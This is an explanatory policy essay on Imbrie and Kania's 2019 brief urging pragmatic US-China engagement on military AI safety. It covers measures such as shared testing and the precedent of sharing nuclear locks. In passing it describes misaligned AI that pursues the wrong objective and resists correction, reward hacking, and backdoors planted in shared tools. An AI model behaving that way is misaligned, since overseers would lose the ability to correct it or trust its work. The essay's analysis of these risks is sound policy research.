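# Imbrie and Kania's case for pragmatic US-China engagement on AI safety

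## The 2019 brief and its argument for cooperating with rivals

In December 2019 Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania published *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief on how the United States should deal with China and Russia on the safety of military artificial intelligence (AI). They recommended pragmatic engagement, meaning selective cooperation with a rival on a few shared dangers without trusting it or ending the competition. Later debate has often left out Russia or shifted to general-purpose AI models, and the brief's reasoning does not automatically apply in either case.

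The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, published the brief. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, had recommended $55 million over five years to launch the center. Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence community's research agency, led it. Imbrie was a senior fellow there. According to his CSET biography, he served on the State Department's policy planning staff and as a speechwriter to Secretary of State John Kerry from 2013 to 2017. Kania was a research fellow whose CSET biography lists Chinese military innovation as her field and a second post at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank.

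US strategy had by then turned towards rivalry. The December 2017 National Security Strategy, which the brief cites, treated China and Russia as competitors, and Imbrie and Kania accepted that. They wanted the United States to promote its own innovation, protect sensitive technology and secure its supply chains, and presented safety talks as one part of a long competition. Abhishek Gupta's 2020 research summary describes the brief as advocating cooperation instead of an arms-race view, which understates how much competition Imbrie and Kania assumed.

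Imbrie and Kania take some of their vocabulary from nuclear policy. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first or in escalating a crisis. Inadvertent escalation is the growth of a conflict through an accident or a misreading, when neither side intended it. For example, a radar crew might mistake a malfunction for an attack, and a commander's response could start an exchange of fire. Surety is assurance that a weapon works when authorised and never otherwise.

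Diplomats sort talks into numbered tracks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 2 talks include only non-officials, such as academics and retired officers, and Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) classes Track 1.5 as unofficial, even though some officials attend.

### The argument in steps

Imbrie and Kania give most of their reasoning in the brief's introduction. They condensed the rest in a January 2020 article, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, for the defence news site Defense One.

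1. Militaries may rush. Leaders have at times shown more enthusiasm for machine learning (software that derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules) than awareness of its risks. In pursuit of an advantage they could field systems that nobody has properly tested. The brief concedes that bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing may slow them down.
2. The systems fail in ways that are hard to foresee. They can behave unpredictably once they leave the laboratory. An adversary can corrupt their data, break into them or exploit quirks in their algorithms. The people who work alongside partly automated systems add errors of another kind, a point for which the brief cites John Hawley's 2017 study *Patriot Wars*.
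3. Deployed systems may interact. When two rival militaries both field such systems, each reacts to a machine that its own designers never had the chance to test against.
4. An accident can then look like an attack. The January 2020 article adds that militaries tend to judge each other's intentions and capabilities by the worst case.
5. Escalation of this sort harms every side, so each has a selfish reason to want the other's systems to be safe.

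The last step in Imbrie and Kania's argument is that cooperation on AI safety requires less trust than ordinary arms control. In arms control, a state gives up something it wants and must trust, or verify, that its rival has done the same. In AI safety, each state is supposed to want the safer system anyway. A government still has to judge whether what a rival tells it about testing is true, but a false answer would harm it less than a hidden missile would. Imbrie and Kania also acknowledge that safety help may let a rival field better weapons sooner.

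Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, supported the first step of the argument by pointing to ordinary military behaviour. Armed forces want to stay ahead of their competitors, or at least not fall behind, so they generally pursue any technology that might help them fight. This explains their interest in AI, but it doesn't show that they will skip the testing, which the argument requires.

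### Poseidon

Imbrie and Kania's example is Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. They open their 2020 article by asking the reader to imagine such a drone straying into another state's territorial waters. Both the brief and the article cite a March 2019 CNBC report, based on people familiar with a US intelligence assessment, that Russia aimed to field Poseidon by 2027.

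Poseidon was still in testing in late October 2026. Thomas Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, traced the slow progress of the *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class built to carry the weapon. Construction began in July 2014 and the navy was due to receive the submarine in 2020, but the shipyard launched it only in November 2025. Russian military blogs reported its first voyage on 17 August 2026. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that a test had, for the first time, both released the drone from a submarine and started the drone's reactor. By July 2026 he was describing the project as in its final stage and moving towards combat duty, Alexei Petrov reported for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

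Forecasts differ on when the *Khabarovsk* will join the navy. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state agency, quoted the head of a fleet-support organisation as saying that it would be soon. The Chinese outlet ifeng (2026), relaying the Russian newspaper Izvestia, put delivery perhaps one or two years away, which makes 2027 about the earliest plausible date. It also reported that experts expected the first drones on combat duty before 2030.

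The Poseidon example supports the argument about the danger of an accident well, perhaps better than Imbrie and Kania knew. According to ifeng, the military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia that Poseidon can wait motionless on duty in the ocean and start its mission when a signal arrives. That would put an uncrewed nuclear weapon at sea in peacetime, and a state that found one off its coast would have little time and even less information to go on. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, for use after the opening exchange of a nuclear war, so a neighbouring state that found a stray one would have to decide whether that exchange was about to begin.

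Poseidon is a poor illustration of the claim that militaries rush. Its carrier took twelve years to go from the start of construction to sea trials, and the weapon has been in development and testing for at least a decade. The reasons for the delay are not public, so nobody outside Russia can attribute it to caution. Poseidon is also not clearly an example of machine learning. Imbrie and Kania describe a drone that can navigate autonomously, and engineers can build autonomous navigation without any learned component.

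### The "arms race" label

Kania had argued against the phrase "AI arms race" before the brief, in an April 2018 article for Defense One, *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*. She wrote that AI is a catch-all name for a range of techniques, rather than a weapon or a single technology. Their military uses include cyber operations, electronic warfare, video analysis, logistics and predictive maintenance. She noted that people often compare AI to electricity or the steam engine, and thought that automation could itself prove highly destabilising by disrupting employment. Researchers and companies in the rival countries were also cooperating extensively, unlike participants in an arms race.

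Her more practical objection was that the label points towards arms control, which she doubted would work. By 13 April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but Kania saw little prospect of one. Private companies drove the field and did much of their work in the open; the Islamic State group was already flying commercial drones; no major military seemed likely to restrict itself; and checking compliance would be "challenging at best". She also recalled a United Nations expert group on information security, which had agreed that international law applies to cyberspace but later failed, partly because the great powers wanted different things.

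The remaining option was risk reduction, for which Kania suggested common testing standards and "circuit breakers" that keep people in control of AI-enabled systems. She pointed to the permissive action link (PAL) as a precedent. The United States developed this coded lock, which prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and later shared it openly.

In a Foreign Affairs article that the brief cites, Paul Scharre (2019) gave a different reason to avoid the label. He argued that the real danger for each country is less that it will fall behind than that the perception of a race will push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Imbrie and Kania likewise warned that the notion of an arms race could make the problem worse, and said that it misdescribes techniques that are not themselves weapons.

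Imbrie and Kania reject the "arms race" label, but their argument begins with militaries hurrying to gain an edge, which is much like a race, and Kania granted in 2018 that military competition was plainly under way. Their objection is to treating AI as a class of armament and to rhetoric that adds to the haste. The case for engagement does not depend on that objection, since a writer can accept the label and still favor risk management. Edward Geist does so in the title of a 2016 article listed in the brief's notes, where he declares it too late to stop the AI arms race and urges managing it instead.

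### Whether each military cares enough about reliability

Imbrie and Kania left open a question their argument depends on, which is how sensitive different countries are to safety and reliability when they field weapons. They wrote that it was beyond the scope of their paper and deserved further analysis.

Engagement has the most to offer when a military would prefer to be careful but hurries because it expects its rival to hurry. A military that values being first above avoiding accidents will be glad to see its rival test slowly, and will keep rushing whatever its diplomats say. One that fears accidents more than delay will test thoroughly anyway, so talks can add only better methods and some reassurance that the other side is doing the same.

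Kania partly answered this in her 2018 article, where she suggested that even militaries that care less about law and ethics may refuse to give up human control, because they would bear the risks themselves. The brief adds that most professional militaries are likely to follow the laws of war, including the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. But these reviews determine whether a weapon is lawful, and a lawful weapon can still be unreliable.

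The three countries also seemed to differ. In their 2020 article, the authors called US policy on AI safety "embryonic". They wrote that Russia was already experimenting with unmanned and potentially autonomous weapons and had fielded some in Syria. Chinese work on AI safety covered the reliability and "controllability" of systems, and also AI's effect on social stability, which is separate from whether a weapon works. This evidence suggests that China has a technical concern American engineers would recognise. The evidence on Russia mainly shows a readiness to deploy, which if anything counts against the premise.

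Reliability also involves a trade-off between two kinds of error. According to Gupta's summary, the full brief calls for a shared understanding of how different governments weigh false positives against false negatives. False alarms from a warning system endanger neighbouring countries, while missed attacks endanger the country that operates it. Two militaries could both care a great deal about reliability and still tune their systems in ways that alarm each other.

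More recent evidence covers only China and the United States. Brookings, in *From Geneva* (2026), reported that its Track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security had lasted through periods of high tension because of mutual interest, despite a lack of mutual trust. It also reported that both Washington and Beijing recognised that AI could raise the risk of unintended escalation. This is close to what Imbrie and Kania predicted, but Brookings was describing its own dialogue, and a government can recognise a risk without committing to do anything about it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, cites a less hopeful judgement by Boudreaux and colleagues that a multilateral agreement on AI remains unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from collective restraint. None of this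 evidence establishes how much testing Chinese or Russian forces require before they field a system. The premise looks plausible for China and largely unsupported for Russia.

### From military systems to general-purpose models

The brief is about systems that a military specifies, tests and owns, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that companies build and offer to almost anyone. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and acting as agents. These developers release their systems with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The report also says that the Chinese Communist Party collapses the boundaries between state, military and private sector.

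Imbrie and Kania worried in 2019 that the diffusion of AI would empower criminals and terrorists. That part of their reasoning is stronger now that diffusion has become much easier. Their remedy fits less well, because two defence ministries that can compare how they test an underwater drone still can't control what a stranger does with a downloaded model.

The failures may also differ in kind. A CNAS report of March 2026 distinguishes unreliable systems from misaligned ones, which have learned an objective other than the one their makers intended. An unreliable system makes errors but may be able to correct course, while a misaligned one may steadily pursue the wrong objective and resist correction. Misalignment can stay hidden until the system is used in real conditions, so testing before deployment, on which much of the 2019 case depends, would catch less. Imbrie and Kania gave the problem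 some attention in their 2020 article, which lists reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task, among the topics that rivals could discuss.

The argument for a shared interest has also changed. Imbrie and Kania considered the danger mutual because a crisis between nuclear powers hurts all of them. In *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), RAND argued that because AI's risks cross borders, the safety of AI systems concerns the United States wherever people develop and deploy them. This argument is broader because it does not depend on a military confrontation, but it is weaker in one respect, since a harm that spreads across borders need not fall equally on both countries.

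The advantage from winning the race may also have grown. Perry World House and RAND, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expected US-China competition to intensify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, got closer. A government that expects a decisive advantage will accept more accident risk to get it first. This strengthens the claim that states will rush and weakens the claim that they will cooperate on safety. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* discusses a proposal for declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029, and warns that China may see such deals as a covert way to contain its rise. Imbrie and Kania asked for less. Their argument depends on both sides wanting to avoid accidents, and it gives neither a reason to give up capability.

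## The measures proposed and the rules for holding talks

Imbrie and Kania arranged their measures in a sequence, starting with ones that need almost no trust. The last measure could give a rival something useful, so they would try it only if the others had worked. The order below follows their January 2020 article, which is also on CSET's website.

| Measure | What the sides exchange | Danger it reduces | What it may reveal |
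|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Meanings of key terms | False agreement and needless dispute | Almost nothing |
| Translating and reviewing research | Published papers, then joint projects | Misreading a rival's aims | Little, unless the work becomes joint |
| Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks | Experts' views on technical faults | Faults that one side has overlooked | Know-how, or how advanced a country's systems are |
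| Shared testing methods | Procedures and standards | Use of poorly tested systems | Weak points, and ways to improve a system |
| AI in nuclear and cyber dialogues | Official accounts of policy and intended use | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Plans, and what would trigger a response |
| Sharing selected safety research | Failsafe designs and similar tools | Accidents with a rival's weapons | The technology itself |

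### Common definitions

American and Chinese officials can both call for "AI safety" but want different things. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the Chinese idea of AI safety extends to social stability. An American delegation could leave a meeting thinking both sides had promised to test targeting software, while the Chinese delegation thought they had promised to control what chatbots say about politics.

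*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies to see where the two countries' vocabularies match. It finds strong overlap on reliability, which the US standards institute NIST defines as performing "as required, without failure". It finds only moderate overlap on robustness, the ability to keep performing in varied conditions, because Chinese sources use the idea without clearly sharing the American definition.

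The difference is clearest in what each country tests. A Chinese state-linked think tank included hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark, but classified them under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much an AI system adds to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. The two governments could therefore both report that they test for chemical dangers while measuring different things.

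These findings come from civilian documents collected in April 2024, and the American ones rely heavily on that executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded. They show that the two countries share a term for reliability, but not that either military applies it.

English terms can also be ambiguous. Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its specification, while arms control negotiators use it to mean checking that the other side has kept its commitments. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use the word in a sense close to the negotiators' and warn their readers about this. They also suggest a common definition of an "AI incident", since countries can't usefully compare incident reports until they agree on what counts as one.

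Definitions won't help much where governments prefer vagueness. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre wrote that international norms for cyberspace were weak partly because definitions were missing and partly because some countries wanted to avoid limits on their behaviour. A glossary could also do harm if American negotiators accepted the broad Chinese meaning of safety, because they would be treating censorship as a safety measure.

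### Translating and reviewing research

According to Gupta, the brief proposes that China and the United States translate and interpret each other's work, and cites the Apollo-Soyuz space mission as an example of science helping diplomacy. Translating public papers reveals nothing new, lowers the chance that one side will mistake a speculative article for a military programme, and may turn up useful methods. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, noted that a 2023 survey of experts on good practice for AI developers seems to have included only Western institutions, so Chinese experts may know practices that others have missed.

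However, published research is a poor guide to what an army has fielded, even when it is translated. Imbrie and Kania wanted to move on to joint reviews of best practice and joint research on selected topics. Their example was standards for verifying and validating autonomous vehicles, a civilian subject with obvious military counterparts.

Much joint research already happens without diplomatic encouragement. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Governments would mostly be steering this work towards safety-critical systems. They would also have to watch it more closely, since a partner can learn skills from a joint project that it would not learn from a finished paper.

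### Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks

For unofficial and mixed talks, Imbrie and Kania wanted concrete technical problems on the agenda. They named these:

- Reward hacking: a cleaning robot, for example, might earn its score by hiding dirt instead of removing it.
- Robustness to shifts in context: a system keeps working when conditions differ from those in which it was trained.
- Scalable oversight: people find ways to supervise systems whose work is too fast, plentiful or difficult to check piece by piece.
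- Verification and validation: engineers check that a system meets its specification, and then that it does its job in real conditions.

Horowitz and Scharre consider Track 2 talks low risk because the participants can't commit their governments to anything, which also limits what the talks can achieve. The benefits are indirect, in that experts come to understand one another and some later enter government. Brookings says its dialogue with Tsinghua University could explore new issues before the two governments had fully worked out their positions.

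Even low-risk talks can leak sensitive information. Guest and Williams, who cite the brief among earlier proposals for topics, describe two kinds of leak. Participants may pass on know-how for building more capable systems, or they may reveal how capable their country's systems already are. They can reveal the latter without stating a secret. If one delegation keeps returning to AI-designed biological weapons, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the first has seen a model that can design them.

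Guest and Williams recommend topics that participants can discuss using public information, and technical work that does little to make a system more useful. Imbrie and Kania's list is not especially safe by that standard, because fixing reward hacking gives developers systems that do what they are told, and any army wants robust weapons. Guest and Williams prefer subjects such as multi-agent safety, which means keeping AI systems safe when they interact. This also fits the brief's argument that unpredictable interactions between rivals' systems are one of the main dangers. However, a useful discussion of multi-agent safety may still depend on details of real systems that neither side wants to describe.

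### Shared testing methods

Engineers call the checks they run on a system testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Imbrie and Kania wanted common standards, shared methods and agreed use cases for this work, beginning with civilian products and perhaps extending to talks between armed forces. Gupta gives the example of judging whether a system can adequately distinguish military from civilian targets, and how far its results can be trusted.

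Bucknall and colleagues think that countries risk little by sharing written protocols, since these mostly record what all parties already know. Joint evaluations are riskier because testers often try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can also improve it. For instance, telling a language model to "think step by step" raised performance on many tasks. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

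Civilian standards are the easier place to start, but the brief is about military systems. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that standards talks avoid national security and focus largely on the safety of commercial products. That would make agreement more likely, but it would leave out underwater drones and warning systems. Engineers might still carry good habits from civilian work into military work, though this can't be relied on.

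A common standard also has no effect if a military skips it, and a testing agreement would be weakest just before and during wars. Horowitz and Scharre observe that the pressure to rush new technology into use has historically been highest at those times, and give the introduction of poison gas in the First World War as a possible example.

### Two thresholds for one warning

Shared tests would not settle how each government weighs false positives against false negatives, which Imbrie and Kania also wanted rivals to understand.

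As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that countries A and B both detect what may be a missile launch by an unknown party. Each must decide whether to put its forces on alert. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, C_false the cost of reacting to a false alarm, and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real attack. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

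p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Country A considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed attack, so it goes on alert only if the probability of an attack is above 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. Country B considers the two errors equally bad, so its threshold is 0.5. Both countries estimate the probability at 0.7. For A, going on alert has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, against 0.7 for waiting, so it waits. For B, the expected loss is 0.3 for going on alert and 0.7 for waiting, so it goes on alert.

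Each country can now misread the other, even though neither's equipment has failed. A would have moved only at 0.9, so it may think that B has much stronger evidence or was looking for a pretext. B would have moved at 0.5, so it may think A stayed calm because it already knows what the launch was. The difference in response would have been less alarming if each had known roughly how the other weighs the two errors.

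Knowing this would not make the 0.7 itself trustworthy. Horowitz and Scharre point out that machine learning generally needs very large data sets, which may not exist for something as rare as a nuclear attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported the launch of five American intercontinental missiles, which CNAS (2023) calls perhaps the most famous close call. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, ignored the warning because he doubted it, and an agreement about thresholds would not have made him doubt it.

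States also have a reason to keep their thresholds vague, since a rival that knew the exact figure would know how far it could go without provoking a response. Governments are more likely to describe their general attitude to false alarms than to give numbers.

### AI in existing official dialogues

Attitudes to warning and escalation are a matter for governments. Imbrie and Kania proposed adding AI to the existing US-China and US-Russia dialogues on nuclear weapons, cyber security and strategic stability. They hoped these talks would at least produce a shared understanding of how greater autonomy could lead to unintended clashes. Gupta's summary also includes reviving the Open Skies idea, in which rivals allow each other some observation.

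A direct channel is most clearly useful for forces that operate near each other. Horowitz and Scharre imagine a military sending an autonomous vehicle into a contested area. The other side could use the channel to ask how the vehicle will behave, and the vehicle's owner could explain what to expect. Officials are under less pressure to look tough in private than in public.

Talks between officials reveal plans, and an official who misleads the other side can do more damage than a professor who does. These talks are also hardest to hold when trust is lowest, which is when both sides need them most. Adding AI to an existing dialogue avoids having to create a new one, but a dispute over missiles or hacking can then end the AI discussion as well.

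### Sharing selected safety research

Imbrie and Kania proposed that, if the earlier measures worked, American, Chinese and Russian experts should discuss which kinds of research each country was willing to share. They suggested sharing research on failsafe mechanisms, which put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong, and supervisory algorithms, which monitor another system's behaviour. They cited the American offer to share PALs as a precedent.

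At this point a country hands over something that works, so the exchange can plainly be one-sided. Bucknall and colleagues also warn of sabotage, since a partner could hide a backdoor in a tool that both sides use. They suggest developing some tools openly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. That approach suits software for checking claims about civilian AI better than it suits weapon components.

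Imbrie and Kania proposed a modest first step, in which initial exchanges would test whether the approach was viable. RAND found that earlier engagement had been important to successful sharing in the PAL case, which suggests that such conversations have some value even if they produce no agreement at the time.

### Rules for the talks

Imbrie and Kania advise starting talks with small, concrete problems and building trust before attempting larger ones. ChinaTalk similarly suggests a working group on one or two areas for official talks. The risk is that a dialogue can spend years on subjects that are easy because little depends on them. According to Gupta, the brief recommends trying a multilateral forum where two governments get stuck.

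They also wanted as much reciprocity and symmetry as possible. This is simple when each side presents a paper, but harder when one side knows more. Reciprocity can also fail before a meeting starts. Guest and Williams mention complaints by American policymakers that the United States must make concessions to China just to get a dialogue.

Participants should suit the stage of the talks. At the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Matching job titles would not fully solve the problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap in both countries between the people who know how to test advanced models and the people with authority to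 make decisions. A useful delegation probably needs people from both groups.

Espionage and technology transfer call for separate precautions. Imbrie and Kania told American participants to pay particular attention to their personal cybersecurity. Even a harmless discussion of testing standards brings a researcher, and perhaps a laptop, within reach of an intelligence service, so a careful agenda can't replace these precautions.

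The rule most likely to cause friction concerns human rights. Imbrie and Kania insisted that talks with China on AI ethics, safety and security address censorship and surveillance, including the use of facial recognition against Uighurs, a mainly Muslim people, in Xinjiang. This is hard to reconcile with starting on easy subjects, and it may lead a Chinese host to cancel the next meeting. But Horowitz and Scharre warn that a state that proclaims AI ethics while using AI for internal repression can undermine the norm itself, especially if other states fail to point out the contradiction. Unofficial talks can help by raising matters that diplomats have set aside for the sake of other goals.

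Imbrie and Kania wanted organisers to evaluate dialogues regularly by their results. But nobody can count the accidents a conversation prevented. A more practical measure is whether officials took up an idea that began in unofficial (Track 2) talks, which depends on the link between those talks and official (Track 1) ones.

In 2020 the link between Track 2 experts and US officials was weak. Imbrie and Kania complained that no single office in the State Department, the Defense Department or elsewhere in the US government appeared to track these dialogues, so officials might not know what experts were discussing or where it could help them. They asked for experts and officials to meet throughout the process. Organisers would have to do this with some restraint, since experts speak freely in Track 2 partly because they do not represent their governments.

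The Asia Society identified a related problem in 2026, when it found that no single US institution was in charge of reducing AI risks with China. It listed nine parts of the government with something to contribute on advanced AI, including the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the State Department. An office that only kept track of the dialogues, as Imbrie and Kania wanted, would be much easier to create than one with authority over all those agencies.

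## Cold War precedents and the risk of helping a rival

The last measure in the sequence, giving a rival working safety technology, is the hardest to defend at home. To support it, Imbrie and Kania cited the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock for nuclear weapons. They also drew smaller lessons from the Apollo-Soyuz space mission and Open Skies.

### The PAL and what the Soviet Union received

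The crew that looks after a weapon fitted with a PAL does not know the code. Leaders send the code with the order to use the weapon, the crew enters it, and a switch then allows the weapon to be armed. Early American PALs were electro-mechanical switches with a single four-digit code, and on some bombs the pilot worked the switch from the cockpit.

The first worry was about allies. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, President John F. Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to fit the weapons with PALs. Officials feared "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". The order to deploy the locks came in June 1962.

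The fear that a lone officer might fire a weapon also applies to an enemy's forces. The United States could hope to deter Soviet leaders by threatening retaliation, but that threat might not deter a Soviet officer acting without orders. Only the Soviet government could stop that officer, and a lock on the weapon would help it do so. The lock would not protect Americans from an attack that Moscow had ordered.

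Accounts differ on whether the United States shared PALs or only offered to. In their Defense One article, Imbrie and Kania wrote that it "developed and offered to share" them, while Kania wrote in her 2018 article that it shared them openly. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. They cite *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a history of nuclear safety assistance by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

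The United States most likely shared basic lock designs with the Soviet Union, which went beyond an offer but stopped short of joint engineering. Explaining a simple lock to engineers gives them most of what they need to build one, but the exchange doesn't prove that Soviet weapons ever carried a lock based on the American design. Bellovin (2004) notes in lecture slides that the history of PALs is not fully documented.

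Bucknall and colleagues argue that the sharing was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises Ding's wider finding that sharing more complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on warhead safety and security from 1994 to 2005. A similar US exchange with China also began in 1994 but ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs.

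RAND compares the Soviet case with the failures to share PALs with China and Pakistan. Circumstances tended to favour sharing in those cases too, but a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered it. American officials also feared that firmer control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk.

On Ding's account, AI is a harder case than the early PAL. An engineer can explain how a four-digit lock works, but nobody can explain in the same way how to make a learned targeting system dependable.

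### Apollo-Soyuz and Open Skies

On 17 July 1975, an American astronaut and a Soviet cosmonaut shook hands in orbit. In *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the handshake the culmination of years of diplomatic and technical work and proposes a US-China project on the safety of human spaceflight.

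The mission supports the brief's modest claim that science can help diplomacy. But the two space agencies were working on a joint mission, and a fault in either spacecraft would have endangered both crews. Two armed forces exchanging information about AI have no such mission, and in a war each would want the other's weapons to fail.

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed mutual observation flights in 1955, during the Cold War, but governments didn't sign the Open Skies Treaty until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the aircraft may carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. These rules let a government look for signs of an attack without learning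 everything a better camera would show.

Gupta presents a revival of Open Skies for AI as a form of soft enforcement and monitoring that would give countries a more accurate picture of one another's capabilities and limitations. He does not explain in his summary what observers would inspect, since software cannot be photographed from the air as a missile base can. A closer equivalent might be an agreed test that shows whether a system meets a standard without revealing how it works. The Open Skies treaty also shows that such an arrangement may not last, since the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

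### Safety that makes a weapon more useful

A PAL restricts the use of a weapon without improving the warhead's yield or the missile's range. Reliability, however, is part of an AI system's performance. If engineers make a targeting system better at telling a bus from a tank, it will hit more tanks as well as fewer buses.

RAND finds the same difficulty in techniques that developers already use:

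- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It can teach respect for freedom and equality, or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party, depending on who does the rating.
- Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. Researchers pursue it mainly to obtain evidence that a system is safe. In a few cases its findings have also inspired more efficient designs, which are no safer but would help Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips.

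RAND also compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster. More trustworthy AI is more likely to end up in important military roles, where a system that is slightly safer but still unreliable could start a crisis.

Imbrie and Kania proposed sharing failsafe mechanisms and supervisory algorithms, which are closer to a permissive action link (PAL) than general improvements in reliability are. For example, a mechanism that shuts down a drone when it loses contact does not make the drone better at finding targets. But the American worry about Pakistan still applies, because a commander who trusts the shutdown mechanism may send the drone closer to a rival's ships, or send more drones.

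Another difference is that the American government controlled PAL technology and could decide to explain it to Moscow, while private companies develop most advanced AI. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. A government that wanted to share a safety technique might first have to persuade a company to give up a trade secret.

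### Whether nuclear arms control is a usable model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn go further and reject the nuclear comparison as a basis for AI policy. Their June 2025 commentary, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, gives three grounds:

1. AI has far more uses. The most important application of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb, whereas most uses of AI will probably be commercial or will support armed forces without being weapons.
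2. Nobody can fence AI off. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which few can obtain. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but smugglers move them, competitors may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
3. The value of AI rises by degrees. Even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's standing, while AI is worth more or less depending on how well it performs.

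An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that AI lacks the sharp line between civil and military programmes that makes nuclear non-proliferation much easier.

Most of this criticism is aimed at schemes to stop AI from spreading, such as an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Imbrie and Kania did not propose such a scheme, and sharing a PAL is a way of managing the danger from a rival's weapons after non-proliferation has failed. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, an approach that fits well with the brief's call for common testing standards.

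Their third ground is more damaging. If the military value of AI rises with each improvement in performance, almost any help with reliability also gives the rival some military advantage. The PAL gave no such advantage, at least as far as the weapon itself was concerned.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, grants that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has limits, because AI is easy to copy once someone has paid for the innovation and governments control it less than they control warheads. McNamara argues that two Cold War ideas are still useful, strategic stability and Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT). In GRIT, one power voluntarily takes a step to reduce a danger and keeps trying to persuade the others to respond in kind.

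GRIT can apply to AI even if AI does not resemble a bomb, because it requires only that each power has some interest in avoiding disaster and that the side moving first risks little if the other refuses. Explaining the PAL met the second condition, because the United States would have lost little if Soviet engineers had ignored the designs. A comparable step today might be publishing the rules a military follows before it fields an autonomous weapon.

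McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to begin, because it puts less weight on military advantage and would benefit from a slower race. That might help with AI in general, but it would do little about the American, Chinese and Russian weapons that the brief is about.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear technology on other grounds. She reviewed 43 works and found that many uses of the analogy do not depend on the two technologies being alike, since researchers can also learn from seeing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her review includes the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, as a cautionary case. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the proposal as an attempt to secure American dominance. China could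 reject American help with AI safety for the same reason, even if the engineering was sound.

### The trade-off in numbers

Imbrie and Kania accept that help with safety may let rivals deploy military systems "more quickly and effectively". They do not estimate the size of that effect or how much the same help would reduce the risk of accidents.

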